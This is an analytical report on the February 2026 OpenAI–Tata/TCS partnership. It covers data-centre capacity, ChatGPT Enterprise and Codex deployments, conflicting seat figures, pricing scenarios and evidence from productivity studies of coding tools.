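# The OpenAI–Tata Group partnership of February 2026 beyond data centres: staff tools, joint selling, training and OpenAI's growth in India

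## What was announced in February 2026, and by whom

In February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced a partnership with the Tata Group, an Indian conglomerate, and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the group's IT services company. Under its best-known term, OpenAI will be the first customer of HyperVault, TCS's data centre business, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity and an option to grow to 1 gigawatt. Tata employees are also to get ChatGPT at work, and TCS engineers are to use OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI and TCS are to build products for particular industries and sell them together. The partnership also includes plans to train professionals and young Indians.

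In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said more than 100 million people in India already used ChatGPT each week. The Tata Group is India's largest multinational business group, according to TCS's company profile in 3BL's *Tata Consultancy Services (TCS)*, and N Chandrasekaran chairs its holding company, Tata Sons. TCS was founded in 1968 and is listed on India's two main stock exchanges. Its revenue was about $30 billion in the year to March 2026. It had 598,056 employees on 30 September 2026, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026).

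TCS is a systems integrator, a company that installs, connects and runs other firms' technology for its clients. A bank or retailer that buys access to an AI model still has to make it work with decades of older software, its own data and its security rules, and many hire an integrator to do that. On a July call with investors (*Transcript for Earnings Conference Call*, 2026), TCS's chief operating officer, Aarthi Subramanian, described the work as helping clients choose among fast-changing technologies and then fitting the choice into what they already own.

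The staff terms centre on two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex. ChatGPT Enterprise, which the Tata side calls "Enterprise ChatGPT", is the version of ChatGPT for large organisations, with central administration of accounts and controls over company data. A seat is one employee's paid licence to use such a product, so the number of seats is the natural measure of a deployment's size. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which writes, tests and reviews software and also does other office tasks.

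An agent here is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task with several steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Companies call such products "agentic". On the July call, TCS gave an example from its own client work. Seven agents, including specialised ones for medical and fraud review, handle workers' compensation claims at an insurer alongside human examiners. Subramanian credited the arrangement with a 40% cut in claim settlement. TCS did not say whose models run the agents, so the example illustrates the kind of product but is not evidence of anything built with OpenAI.

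### Why TCS has four roles

Under the partnership, TCS staff are to use ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex. TCS is also to help sell OpenAI's products, provide training and supply OpenAI with data-centre capacity.

HyperVault, TCS's data centre business, acts much like a landlord. It follows a colocation model, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* of October 2025, in which the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants bring or arrange their own computers. OpenAI therefore pays HyperVault for space, while TCS, as a user of ChatGPT Enterprise, would ordinarily pay OpenAI for seats. Neither company has published either amount.

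"Reseller" describes TCS less well. In the press release of 19 February, Tata Group (2026) described TCS as "deploying, integrating, and scaling" OpenAI's platforms for customers worldwide. This is an integrator's ordinary work, and the release does not mention TCS buying OpenAI licences and reselling them for its own account. As a trainer, TCS is to work with the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, on AI training for young people.

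The combination is deliberate, at least on TCS's side. Partnerships between integrators and software makers used to be mainly about selling. The integrators brought in customers, and the software maker ranked them in tiers. In TCS's *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026), held on 9 April, an HSBC analyst asked which tier TCS held with the AI companies and whether tiers still mattered. Subramanian replied that TCS wanted "360-degree partnerships", in which the AI company can rent capacity from HyperVault, TCS uses the AI company's products itself, and the two build solutions for particular industries and sell jointly. Subramanian likened the joint selling to past partnerships and did not include training in the list.

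Running a tool across its own workforce helps an integrator sell it, because the integrator can show clients the results and has staff who know the tool. On the same call, TCS's head of human resources, Sudeep Kunnumal, described this as the company being its own "customer zero", though the examples were from recruitment and staff training and none involved OpenAI.

The newer factor is HyperVault, which gives TCS something that AI companies need and most integrators cannot offer. In its statement on the year's results, published in Tata World as *TCS closes FY26 with improving sequential growth momentum and strong deal wins*, TCS credits the investment as "a catalyst" for its partnerships with OpenAI, AMD and ABB. TCS had reason to tell shareholders that an expensive new business was already bringing other benefits, so the claim warrants some caution. OpenAI has not described the deal as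 an exchange of rent for software contracts, and the trade publication DataCentreNews UK reported the infrastructure part as a separate multi-year agreement. The data centre plausibly helped OpenAI and TCS reach the rest of the deal, but no published term links the two.

### Two announcements, two lists of terms

OpenAI launched a national programme, with Tata as its first partner, in a post titled "Introducing OpenAI for India", dated 18 February 2026. The Tata Group and TCS issued their press release from Mumbai, dated 19 February. The dates probably differ only because of time zones, since Reuters' *Tata's data centre business signs up OpenAI as first customer* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its statement on Thursday, 19 February.

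The OpenAI post also covers things that do not involve Tata, such as ChatGPT licences for universities and new offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru. The table omits these and the data centre.

| Term | The OpenAI post (18 February) | The Tata release (19 February) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff access to ChatGPT | Tata Group "plans to deploy" ChatGPT Enterprise across its employees over several years, starting with hundreds of thousands at TCS | "Several thousand" Tata Group employees "will get access"; no dates |
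| Codex | TCS "intends to use" it to standardise software development across teams | TCS "will leverage" it to improve software engineering |
| Industry-specific agents | Absent | OpenAI and TCS "will come together to build" them |
| Joint selling | Absent | TCS and OpenAI "will jointly enable" Indian and global companies to adopt AI products |
| OpenAI Certifications | TCS becomes the first participating organisation outside the United States | Absent |
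| Youth programme | Absent, apart from a line in Chandrasekaran's statement | The OpenAI Foundation and TCS "will collaborate"; the objective is better livelihoods for at least one million young people |

Only staff access and Codex appear in both the OpenAI post and the Tata release, and the two differ widely on how many employees will get access. The agreement between OpenAI and TCS to sell together appears only in the Tata release, and the certifications appear only in the OpenAI post.

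The two announcements probably differ partly because they were written for different readers. OpenAI filed its post under "Global Affairs" and wrote it for the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, which was about what AI could do for India, so a plan to sell to companies worldwide was less relevant. TCS sent its text to investors, who care about new sales. This does not explain why the Tata release leaves out the certifications, since companies like to announce being first outside the United States.

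Chandrasekaran's statement is nearly identical in the two texts. In the OpenAI post, only his line "Together we will skill India's youth" alludes to the youth programme. He also makes a general remark about OpenAI and TCS transforming industries. Both texts quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but only the Tata version mentions "our partnership with Tata Group".

Neither published list includes a consumer term, although the Tata release opens with a promise of innovation "across enterprise, consumer, and social sectors" and goes on to give enterprise terms and a social one. There is no ChatGPT feature in a Tata shop or app, no bundle, and no discount for Tata's customers. Such a term would have been possible, since the group has large consumer businesses, from cars to watches to an airline.

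### What the verbs commit the companies to

OpenAI chose cautious verbs for what Tata would do. Tata "plans" to deploy ChatGPT Enterprise, and TCS "intends" to use Codex. These are reports by a supplier of what its customer has in mind, and a customer can change a plan without breaking a promise. For its own part OpenAI mostly wrote "will": it will become HyperVault's first customer and will expand its certifications. (It only "plans" to open its new offices, so the caution was not reserved for Tata.)

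The Tata release uses firmer verbs: employees "will get" access and TCS "will leverage" Codex. But it gives a much smaller number and no date, while OpenAI's "hundreds of thousands" is part of a plan spanning several years. Combining Tata's "will" with OpenAI's number would describe a commitment that neither side made.

"Will" is also a weaker commitment than it seems when the action is vague. The statement that OpenAI and TCS will "come together to build impactful industry-specific solutions" doesn't specify how many products, for which industries or by what year, so it would be hard to say when they had failed to do it.

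The infrastructure term, that HyperVault and OpenAI "have agreed to a multi-year partnership", is the only one in the Tata release that describes an agreement already made. It includes a quantity and an "option", a word that usually means a right under a contract. The OpenAI post uses the softer phrase "potential to scale" instead of "option".

The same difference appeared on TCS's April call with analysts. Subramanian said TCS had a "committed capacity" of 100 megawatts from OpenAI, but on ChatGPT Enterprise TCS said only "we made an announcement". This is weak evidence, since people speaking live do not weigh every phrase. Still, it fits the February texts, in which the data centre reads like a contract and the rest like work the companies hoped to carry out. There may well be signed contracts behind the software terms too, though neither side quoted from any.

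### What neither side disclosed

Neither the OpenAI post nor the Tata release gives the price per seat, the number of seats bought, the length of the contract, whether either side may deal with rivals, or what happens if one of them falls short. The conflicting staff figures count employees who might get access, not licences bought. In the OpenAI post, "over the next several years" describes the pace of the deployment, not the length of the contract. In the Tata release, "multi-year" refers to the data centre.

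Indian rules require listed companies to tell the stock exchanges about material events, and TCS filed a notice on 19 February under the reference TCS/PR/SE/68/2025-26. *TCS Advances AI Push With OpenAI Partnership to Build Infrastructure* (2026), an account of the filing by the Indian stockbroker HDFC SKY, follows the press release term by term and adds no price, seat count or penalty. The reference number also suggests that the filing contained little beyond the press release, because number 67 in the series, which TCS (2026) sent three days earlier about a deal with the chipmaker AMD, was a short covering letter with a press release attached.

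TCS's filings can be far more exact. When the investment firm TPG took 49% of HyperVault, TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026) gave the number and class of the shares, the sum HyperVault received (about ₹199 crore, or ₹1.99 billion), and the dates of the original agreement and of completion. The regulator asks for these details when a company gives up part of a subsidiary, so their absence from the OpenAI announcement doesn't suggest concealment. It does leave promotional text as the only public record of the software terms.

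The earnings calls add little. In April TCS's finance chief, Samir Seksaria, listed OpenAI among the partnerships in which the company had increased its investment. Together with extra marketing and client events, these investments reduced the quarter's operating margin by half a percentage point, or roughly ₹350 crore (about $38 million) on revenue of ₹70,698 crore. Seksaria did not separate OpenAI's share from that of AMD, ServiceNow and other partners, so the figure does not show what the OpenAI deal cost. In July the TCS executives did not mention OpenAI by name. They did give a licence count for its rival Anthropic, 50,000, which suggests that TCS has no general rule against publishing such numbers.

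Exclusivity is the only gap that other evidence partly fills. On the April call, Subramanian said that TCS was already working with Anthropic and the French company Mistral, and was discussing similar arrangements with other AI companies. The OpenAI post lists HCLTech, which competes with TCS for the same integration work, among OpenAI's recent Indian partners. An unpublished exclusive right could still cover something narrower, such as one jointly built product, but a general one would be hard to reconcile with both companies' public work with other partners.

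## ChatGPT Enterprise for Tata employees

In their February announcements, Tata and OpenAI gave different numbers for how many Tata employees are to get ChatGPT Enterprise. Tata wrote "several thousand", while OpenAI described a plan "starting with hundreds of thousands of TCS employees". If "several thousand" means about 5,000 and "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, OpenAI's number is at least 40 times Tata's.

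At least one early report, Padmanabhan's (2026) *OpenAI partners with TCS on AI deployment, plans new offices* in the Indian magazine Business Today, gave OpenAI's larger number and left out Tata's smaller one. The article follows the OpenAI post almost line by line, so it doesn't confirm the number independently. Its one change was to soften OpenAI's description of the plan as "one of the largest enterprise AI deployments in the world" by saying that it could "potentially" become one.

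### Several thousand or hundreds of thousands

The simplest way to reconcile the numbers is to treat several thousand as the first batch of a much larger rollout. Companies usually try new software on a limited group before giving it to everyone, and OpenAI allowed several years for the whole plan. The phrase "starting with" conflicts with this reading, since a rollout that starts with hundreds of thousands of people does not start with several thousand. But OpenAI may have meant only that TCS would go first among the Tata companies. In that case, "hundreds of thousands" would loosely describe the size of TCS's workforce and would not specify the size of the first batch.

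Alternatively, Tata may have ordered several thousand seats, and OpenAI may have been describing an ambition. This would fit the firm verb in the Tata release and the cautious one in OpenAI's post. TCS also had more reason to avoid overstating the deal, since it had to answer to the stock exchanges for its text and could face legal trouble, while OpenAI was a private company. However, neither text mentions an order, and several thousand people could get access through a free trial.

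The rest of the Tata release gives this reading some support. It includes large and distant numbers but labels them, as with the data centre's "option" and the youth programme's "objective". Tata could have added a similar phrase about extending ChatGPT to hundreds of thousands of staff. Perhaps it had agreed to nothing of that size, or did not want investors to hold it to the number.

The companies may also have been counting different people. According to the Tata release, several thousand "Tata Group employees" get access to ChatGPT. The release then adds, "In addition, TCS will leverage OpenAI's Codex", which could mean that the several thousand work elsewhere in the group and the TCS staff are additional. But it would be odd for TCS's own press release to omit by far the largest part of the deployment. This reading also fits poorly with OpenAI's order of events, in which TCS comes first.

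The wording could also conceivably be a drafting error, with a word dropped from "several hundred thousand", though there is no positive evidence of this. The same wording appears on Tata Group's newsroom page and in the PDF, but both presumably come from one master text, so the match is only weak evidence against an error.

The conflict is probably best explained by a rollout that starts with a small first batch and is meant to become large. In that case, several thousand is the only number that the Tata side gave on the record.

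### The size of the gap

TCS had 584,519 employees at the end of March 2026, its head of human resources told analysts on the company's April call. At that headcount, 5,000 seats would cover 0.9% of staff and 200,000 would cover 34%.

At the lower number, ChatGPT would be a tool for specialists. TCS took on 14,000 graduates in a single quarter, according to the TCS call in July, so 5,000 seats would not have covered that intake. On the same call, Subramanian said TCS wanted at least 1% of its employees, or a little under 6,000 people, to work as "forward deployed engineers", who join a client's team in small squads to solve a specific problem quickly. TCS has not linked that target to the ChatGPT seats, but several thousand seats would be enough for a group of about that size.

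If a third of the workforce had ChatGPT, however, it would be ordinary office equipment. The Pioneer's *Indian firms move from AI experimenting to core integration* (2026), citing Microsoft's data, reports that TCS and its rivals Infosys and Wipro together expanded their use of Microsoft 365 Copilot to more than 300,000 employees within six months. Copilot was easier to adopt because it is built into Word, Excel and Outlook, which office workers already use. Still, the example makes hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT seats at TCS look feasible, if TCS wanted to pay for them.

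TCS's workforce is a better comparison for the 5,000 seats than the Tata Group's total of about a million employees, because TCS staff do most of their work at a computer. Many of the group's employees work in steel plants, car factories, hotels and shops, where a chatbot licence for office work would be of limited use.

### What the seats would cost

Tata's price is not public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 without a list price and negotiated each contract, and a customer of TCS's size could expect a discount. The table therefore assumes a price, with $20 a month as its middle case. OpenAI charged individuals in the United States that much for ChatGPT Plus when it introduced that subscription in 2023. The table also uses $10 and $40 to show how much the result depends on the price.

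| Seats | Share of TCS staff, March 2026 | Yearly cost at $10 a month | At $20 a month | At $40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9% | $0.6 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 200,000 | 34% | $24 million | $48 million | $96 million |
| 584,519 | 100% | $70 million | $140 million | $281 million |

An outsider would mainly need the number of seats to judge the term's value to OpenAI, because the seat count matters far more than the price. Even if OpenAI charged $40 per seat in the small deployment and $10 in the large one, the large one would still bring in ten times the revenue.

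Tata may pay for more than seats. In 2025 OpenAI began selling business customers credits for using its more advanced features beyond what a seat includes. A few thousand engineers who run long tasks all day could in principle cost more than a much larger number of people who ask an occasional question. The table leaves out spending on credits because there is no basis for estimating it.

The amounts are modest for TCS. At $20 a month, a seat costs $240 a year, while TCS's revenue per employee was about $51,000 in the year to March 2026. A seat would pay for itself if it raised the revenue an employee brings in by about 0.5%. Whether it does depends on how TCS charges. If a client pays by the hour, an employee who finishes sooner bills less, and TCS gains only if it can sell the freed time to another client. If the client pays a fixed price, TCS keeps the saving until the contract is up for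 renewal. TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, said on the July call that in most places the company passes productivity gains of around 10% to 15% on to clients. He was talking about AI in client work generally and did not mention ChatGPT.

TCS's accounts do not show which number is right. At $20 a month, 200,000 seats would cost $12 million a quarter, or about 0.16% of TCS's revenue. In April TCS's finance chief listed costs as small as 0.1% of revenue separately, so a deployment of that size would be just large enough to list. But he grouped the cost of all partnerships with marketing, and in July he gave no figure for partnerships. 5,000 seats would cost $300,000 a quarter, which would be too small to list separately anyway.

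### What ChatGPT Enterprise adds

ChatGPT Enterprise gives employees much the same chat window as anyone else, and the employer pays mainly for what comes with it. Because ChatGPT is popular in India, many TCS employees probably used it before the deal. If so, TCS is partly buying control over how its staff already use ChatGPT through personal accounts.

The company connects ChatGPT to the system that holds its staff accounts, so employees sign in with their work identity. The system can automatically create a ChatGPT account when somebody joins and close it when they leave. This matters because TCS hires and loses tens of thousands of people a year, and an account left open after an employee leaves is a way into company information. Administrators can also see how many people use the product and how often.

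Access control lets administrators turn features on or off for each department. For instance, they can let the legal team upload documents but block the team's connection to outside websites. They can also set how long ChatGPT keeps conversations, and they can export records for the company's compliance staff.

The connection to internal data makes the product more than a general chatbot. An administrator can link ChatGPT to the services that store a company's documents, messages and code, such as Microsoft SharePoint or Google Drive. An employee writing a proposal for a retailer could then ask which similar projects TCS has done, and ChatGPT would search the company's files for the answer. It is supposed to use only files that the employee could already open.

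That safeguard depends on permissions being set correctly. In most large companies, some files are open to far more people than anyone intended and stay private only because nobody knows where to look. A good search tool makes those files easy to find. The problem is more serious for TCS than for most employers because one team may serve a bank while another serves the bank's competitor, and an answer to the second team must not draw on the first team's documents.

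By default, OpenAI does not train its models on a business customer's prompts, files or answers, whereas people with personal accounts have to switch training off. A client's contract pasted into ChatGPT Enterprise should therefore not shape a model that other people use. The text still leaves TCS, because OpenAI's servers process it and OpenAI stores it for as long as the customer's settings and the law require. Customers can ask OpenAI to store data in particular countries, including India.

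### From licence to regular use

After a company signs a contract, several things have to happen before employees use the product regularly. Security staff review the product and decide which kinds of information employees may enter. Administrators create accounts and set permissions, usually for a pilot group. They connect a few sources of internal data and check that the permissions work. Managers then work out which of their teams' tasks the tool is good for and train people in those. It makes sense to add tens of thousands of users at a time only after these steps are done.

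The security review tends to dominate. TCS (2026) published a survey in November in which executives in 25 countries ranked security, risk and governance as the leading factor in how and where companies deploy AI, ahead of cost, speed and ease of deployment. TCS has an interest in this finding because it sells help with these problems, though the result is not surprising.

TCS's use of ChatGPT has to satisfy its clients as well as its own security staff. Its employees work from 202 delivery centres in 55 countries, according to the company profile in the Tata release, and many of them work mainly in a client's systems. A bank may forbid contractors to enter its data into any outside AI tool, or may insist on a tool it has approved. TCS can buy a ChatGPT seat for an engineer on that project, but the engineer may be allowed to use it only for internal work such as training, timesheets and proposals.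 The number of seats could therefore overstate how much a company uses ChatGPT in its business, particularly if it is an IT services company.

Giving employees ChatGPT accounts is quicker than changing how they work. Subramanian told analysts in April that clients had bought AI tools but "have not yet reaped the expected productivity benefits". She was promoting TCS's services, which are meant to close that gap, but there is no obvious reason why TCS's own staff would avoid the same problem.

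"Deployment" can therefore refer to quite different numbers. A hypothetical company might pay for 5,000 seats and create 4,500 accounts, but have 3,000 people sign in during a typical week and 1,000 use the tool for a substantial part of their work. A supplier will naturally prefer to quote the largest number. Both February announcements concern access, which is closer to the number of seats or accounts than to the number of active users. Even a confirmed seat count would not show how many employees had changed the way they work.

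### The evidence since February

Later statements add very little. On the April call, Subramanian repeated the term in nearly the same words as the Tata release, "empowering Tata group employees with ChatGPT enterprise", and gave no number or date. The call came seven weeks after the announcement, so the lack of a progress report was unsurprising.

In his chairman's letter in TCS's annual report for 2025–26, Chandrasekaran wrote that TCS had scaled up what it calls its "Human+AI" operating model, and cited $2.3 billion in annualised revenue from AI services, as The Week's *AI becoming infrastructure of intelligence TCS Chairman N Chandrasekaran* (2026) reports. TCS earns that money from clients, so the figure doesn't show which tools its own employees have.

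TCS's executives did not mention OpenAI or ChatGPT on the July call, although Krithivasan's opening remarks listed partnerships with leading AI companies. The most likely reason is that the list covered that quarter's news, and the OpenAI deal was from the quarter before. But if TCS had given ChatGPT to a third of its workforce between April and June, someone would probably have mentioned it. The obvious person to do so was the head of human resources, who reported 14.6 million hours of staff learning in those three months.

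In October Business Standard's *No impact of Tata Sons board tussle on TCS* (2026) asked Subramanian where TCS stood one year after setting out to become a leading provider of AI services. She pointed to annualised AI revenue, which had risen from $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion, and to progress at HyperVault. She did not mention the ChatGPT deployment, but the question was mainly about services for clients, so the omission too is weak evidence.

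TCS's silence about its number of ChatGPT users carries some weight because Claude is not the only other product for which it has published a count. In June it said more than 100,000 employees were using Copilot, and in April it said its own AI learning coach had helped more than 100,000 employees. TCS would probably also report several hundred thousand ChatGPT seats if it had them, since OpenAI's name would impress both clients and investors. The silence could have an innocent explanation, such as a confidentiality clause or an agreement to let OpenAI announce the milestone, but it fits a small or slow rollout better than a large one.

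Neither earnings call included the seat count missing from the February announcements, and none of the statements above describes a Tata employee using ChatGPT Enterprise. The rollout may well have begun. Tata could easily provide the several thousand promised seats without outsiders noticing, especially since its release did not name the companies whose employees would get them. A few hundred seats each at a carmaker, a steel producer, an airline and a dozen other Tata businesses would be enough, and TCS would have no particular reason to mention them to its own shareholders.

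## Codex in TCS's software engineering

ChatGPT Enterprise is for general office work, whereas Codex affects the engineering work that TCS mainly sells. In its February post, OpenAI wrote that TCS intends to use Codex "to standardize AI-native software development across teams".

"AI-native" has no fixed definition, but it usually means that a team designs its work around an agent. An engineer describes what the software should do, the agent writes a first version of the code and tests, and the engineer checks the result. Older coding assistants only suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, so teams could adopt them without changing how they worked.

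To standardise this, TCS might give its teams a shared template for specifications, rules on what to test, and a list of actions the agent may not take without approval. Codex reads standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md, so TCS could put many of these rules there and copy the file from project to project. TCS often moves engineers between clients, and a common method would save them from learning a new one each time.

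TCS could standardise the method more easily than the tool, because clients have their own preferences. On TCS's July call, Krithivasan said he expected most large companies to use several AI models. But the Tata release does not commit TCS to a common method.

### From an old program to a new release

Suppose a bank calculates interest on savings accounts with a 30-year-old program whose programmers have retired. It hires TCS to rewrite the program in a modern language. The table shows one plausible division of the work.

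| Stage | Codex | TCS engineer | Client's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Reads the old code and drafts a description of its rules | Checks the draft with people who know the system | To let the agent read the code, and to decide which rules to keep |
| Code | Writes the new program in small pieces | Chooses the design, divides up the work, rejects poor versions | To include code written by an agent, if the contract restricts it |
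| Tests | Writes and runs tests, then fixes failures | Decides what the tests must cover | To use customer records, or copies with the personal details removed |
| Review | Looks for bugs and security flaws | Reads the changes and takes responsibility for them | Approval by the bank's own engineers, if the contract requires it |
| Release | Prepares scripts and notes | Carries out the release and watches for faults | Before anything reaches the live system |

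The specification is often the hardest part. For example, Codex might find that a bank's old program rounds interest down for accounts opened before 1998. It can describe the rule, but the code may not show whether the rule is a mistake, a legal requirement or an old promise to customers. The engineer has to ask the bank to decide what to do with it. If nobody asks, the agent may drop the rule as an oddity, and thousands of customers will get the wrong interest.

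Testing carries a similar risk, because an agent that misunderstands a rule can make the same mistake in the code and in the tests, which will then pass. It is safer to run the old and new programs on the same accounts and compare every result. That requires realistic data, so the bank's permission matters at this stage too.

Other companies already use Codex for parts of this process. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Codex to enterprises worldwide* (2026), Cisco uses it to understand large, connected collections of code, Virgin Atlantic to test more of its code, and the finance company Ramp to speed up code review. OpenAI gives no measurements for these uses. Cognizant, a competitor of TCS, said in April that its engineers were already using Codex on client projects. It uses Codex to write, restructure, test and document code, and reserves human judgement for "where it is needed most". The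 statement is promotional, but it suggests that at least some clients allow this use.

Few companies are likely to let an agent handle the release alone. In the survey TCS published in November, 10% of respondents said they let AI act without human oversight.

### Why client projects need more than a licence

In most outsourcing contracts, the client owns the code that TCS writes or maintains, and TCS promises to keep it confidential. Codex sends parts of that code to OpenAI's models even when it runs on an engineer's own computer, so using it means sharing the client's property with another company. The code may also contain passwords or a bank's fraud-detection rules.

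Codex can also run commands, install outside software and change files, within the access the engineer gives it. The client's security staff will want to know which files it can reach, whether it can connect to the internet and who keeps the record of its actions. Codex has settings for much of this, but the client and TCS still have to agree on them.

Since January 2025 the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required banks and other financial companies to keep a register of their technology suppliers, including subcontractors that support important services. If TCS sends a European bank's code to OpenAI, the bank may have to treat OpenAI as one of those subcontractors and assess the risk.

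A client that accepts coding agents may have chosen one other than Codex. TCS's engineers would then use the client's tool, and their own Codex licences would go unused on that project. Subramanian said in July that companies were combining agents from the tools they had already bought with agents built for a particular task. If a client already has Codex, TCS's engineers may use it every day through the client's account without TCS buying anything.

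TCS can introduce Codex fastest on software it owns, such as its banking product BaNCS, because it needs no outside permission. New contracts come next, since TCS can include Codex in the terms. Older contracts may have to wait for renewal unless the client agrees to a change, though that wait may be getting shorter. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, reports that clients are increasingly revisiting contracts early because AI has reduced the time and staff the work needs. These clients want lower prices, so the renegotiation is a good time for TCS to ask for permission to use the tools that would make those prices possible.

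### The price cut on a $100 million contract

Krithivasan's range of 10% to 15% for the gains passed on to clients is imprecise. When an analyst asked later on the July call how to apply it, he described it instead as the gain TCS achieves with AI over the life of a project. He called it "a rule of thumb" and said extra work from the same clients usually makes up for it.

The example below treats the range as a price cut. It assumes a contract worth $100 million at the old price and a 24% operating margin, which was TCS's company-wide margin that quarter, so the work costs TCS $76 million. It also assumes that three-quarters of this cost, or $57 million, pays for engineers' labour, and that AI does not reduce the other $19 million. The labour share is a guess, since TCS does not publish costs by contract.

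| | 10% price cut | 15% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| New price for the same work | $90 million | $85 million |
| Cost at which TCS keeps a 24% margin | $68.4 million | $64.6 million |
| Cost saving needed | $7.6 million | $11.4 million |
| Labour saving needed to keep the 24% margin | 13% | 20% |
| Labour saving needed to keep the $24 million profit | 18% | 26% |
| Extra sales needed to return to $100 million | $10 million | $15 million |
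| Extra work this represents, at the new prices | 11% | 18% |

The percentage saving in labour has to be larger than the price cut because labour is only part of the cost. To save 13% of labour, engineers must produce about 15% more per hour, and to save 20% they must produce 25% more. If Codex and similar products cost $1 million over the contract, the labour savings needed to keep the margin rise from 13% to 15% and from 20% to 22%.

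TCS would do worse if it saved only 10% of its labour costs and still cut the price by 10%. It would save $5.7 million, and its margin would fall to about 22%. If both figures were 15%, the margin would be just under 21%. But if TCS cut the price only by the amount it saved, the client would pay 5.7% less and TCS would keep its $24 million profit.

TCS's margin also depends on when the savings arrive. Krithivasan said TCS can promise clients savings early and even out the effect over the contract. Suppose the $100 million is spread evenly over five years, and TCS cuts the price by 10% from the start but saves only 5% of labour in the first year. Its margin that year would be about 19%, and it would have to recover the difference later. To do so, TCS needs its tools and its engineers' use of them to keep improving, which seems a reasonable expectation given how quickly coding agents have improved.

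Clients across the industry are pressing for these cuts. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) describes demands for steep price reductions and a shift towards fees based on results instead of hours. More than half of TCS's 200 largest clients have already renegotiated their contracts over AI efficiency, according to an analysis by the brokerage Kotak Neo cited in EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026).

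Kotak Neo expects AI to reduce Indian IT companies' revenue by about 3% to 3.5% a year until fiscal 2029. The bank Nomura expects a reduction of 3% to 4% in the year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). These estimates are consistent with Krithivasan's range, since a price cut of 10% to 15% at each renewal would reduce revenue by about 2.5% to 4% a year if contracts are renewed every four years on average.

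The extra work has so far roughly made up for the loss at TCS. AI services brought in 10.1% of its revenue between July and September, up from 5.1% a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. Total revenue grew by 2.4% in dollars. These figures imply that AI revenue rose by about $390 million while all other revenue fell by about $210 million, or 3%. The calculation is rough because TCS decides which work counts as AI. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) raises the question of whether such revenue comes from new demand or replaces older services. By the calculation above, about half of the increase replaced revenue that TCS lost elsewhere.

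TCS shows little sign yet of needing fewer people. Its workforce grew by 2.3% between the end of March and the end of September, while quarterly revenue in dollars rose by only 0.3%. Many of the new employees are graduates who may not be working for clients yet, so these figures don't rule out savings on individual projects. But any savings are too small to show in the company's totals.

### Measured effects of coding tools

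Whether TCS can save 13% to 20% of its labour depends on how much coding agents help in practice. The published experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because they tested different tools and different kinds of programmer.

Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, TCS's competitor Accenture and another large company. The companies gave randomly selected developers access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as they typed. Developers who used it completed an estimated 26% more tasks, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which is encouraging for TCS because it hires many graduates.

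METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). In the study, 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust engineers' own estimates of how much AI improves their productivity.

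METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. METR concluded that the experiment probably understated the benefit.

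In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, Sarkar (2025) studied coding agents at companies that used the coding tool Cursor. After Cursor made its agent the default, these companies added 39% more finished code changes each week, relative to companies that did not use Cursor. The study was not a randomised experiment, and the number of changes is an imperfect measure of output because an agent may split the same work into more pieces.

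None of these settings closely resembles an old client system. TCS's engineers may not know the code well, so an agent that can read all of it should help them more than it helped METR's experts. But TCS's engineers also spend much of a project in meetings, waiting for approvals and working out what the client wants, and a coding tool helps less with that. A 26% rise in tasks per developer saves about 21% of labour. If the tool speeds up only half of the work on a project, the saving falls to about 10%, too little to cover a 10% price cut in the example above. The 39% figure would give about 14%, which is just enough. Today's agents are considerably stronger than the ones in these studies, so TCS may now be able to do better.

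### TCS's results with AI and with Codex

TCS has published results from using AI in software work, but it has not attributed any of them to Codex. On its April call, TCS described a British retailer for which its agents turned loose requirements into structured specifications and helped with coding, testing and deployment. This process, which is close to what OpenAI calls AI-native, cut deployment cycle time by about 40%. TCS did not name the model. For a European airline, TCS used Google's Gemini to reconstruct the rules inside old crew management systems, so it does not depend on Codex for this kind of work.

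The 40% also measures cycle time rather than labour. Cycle time includes the days a change spends waiting for approval, so a team that goes from ten days to six may have removed four days of waiting and still work the same number of hours. Similarly, TCS said in July that 70 agents had helped another large retailer fix problems 30% faster and reduce incidents by 80%. These are benefits to the client and don't show how many engineers TCS still needs.

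TCS's profits don't settle the question either. Its operating margin stayed at 24% between July and September, while HCLTech's rose 1.3 percentage points to 18.2% (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*). HCLTech partly credited its internal use of AI. But margins also depend on wages, exchange rates and the mix of contracts, and neither company's figure isolates the effect of one coding tool.

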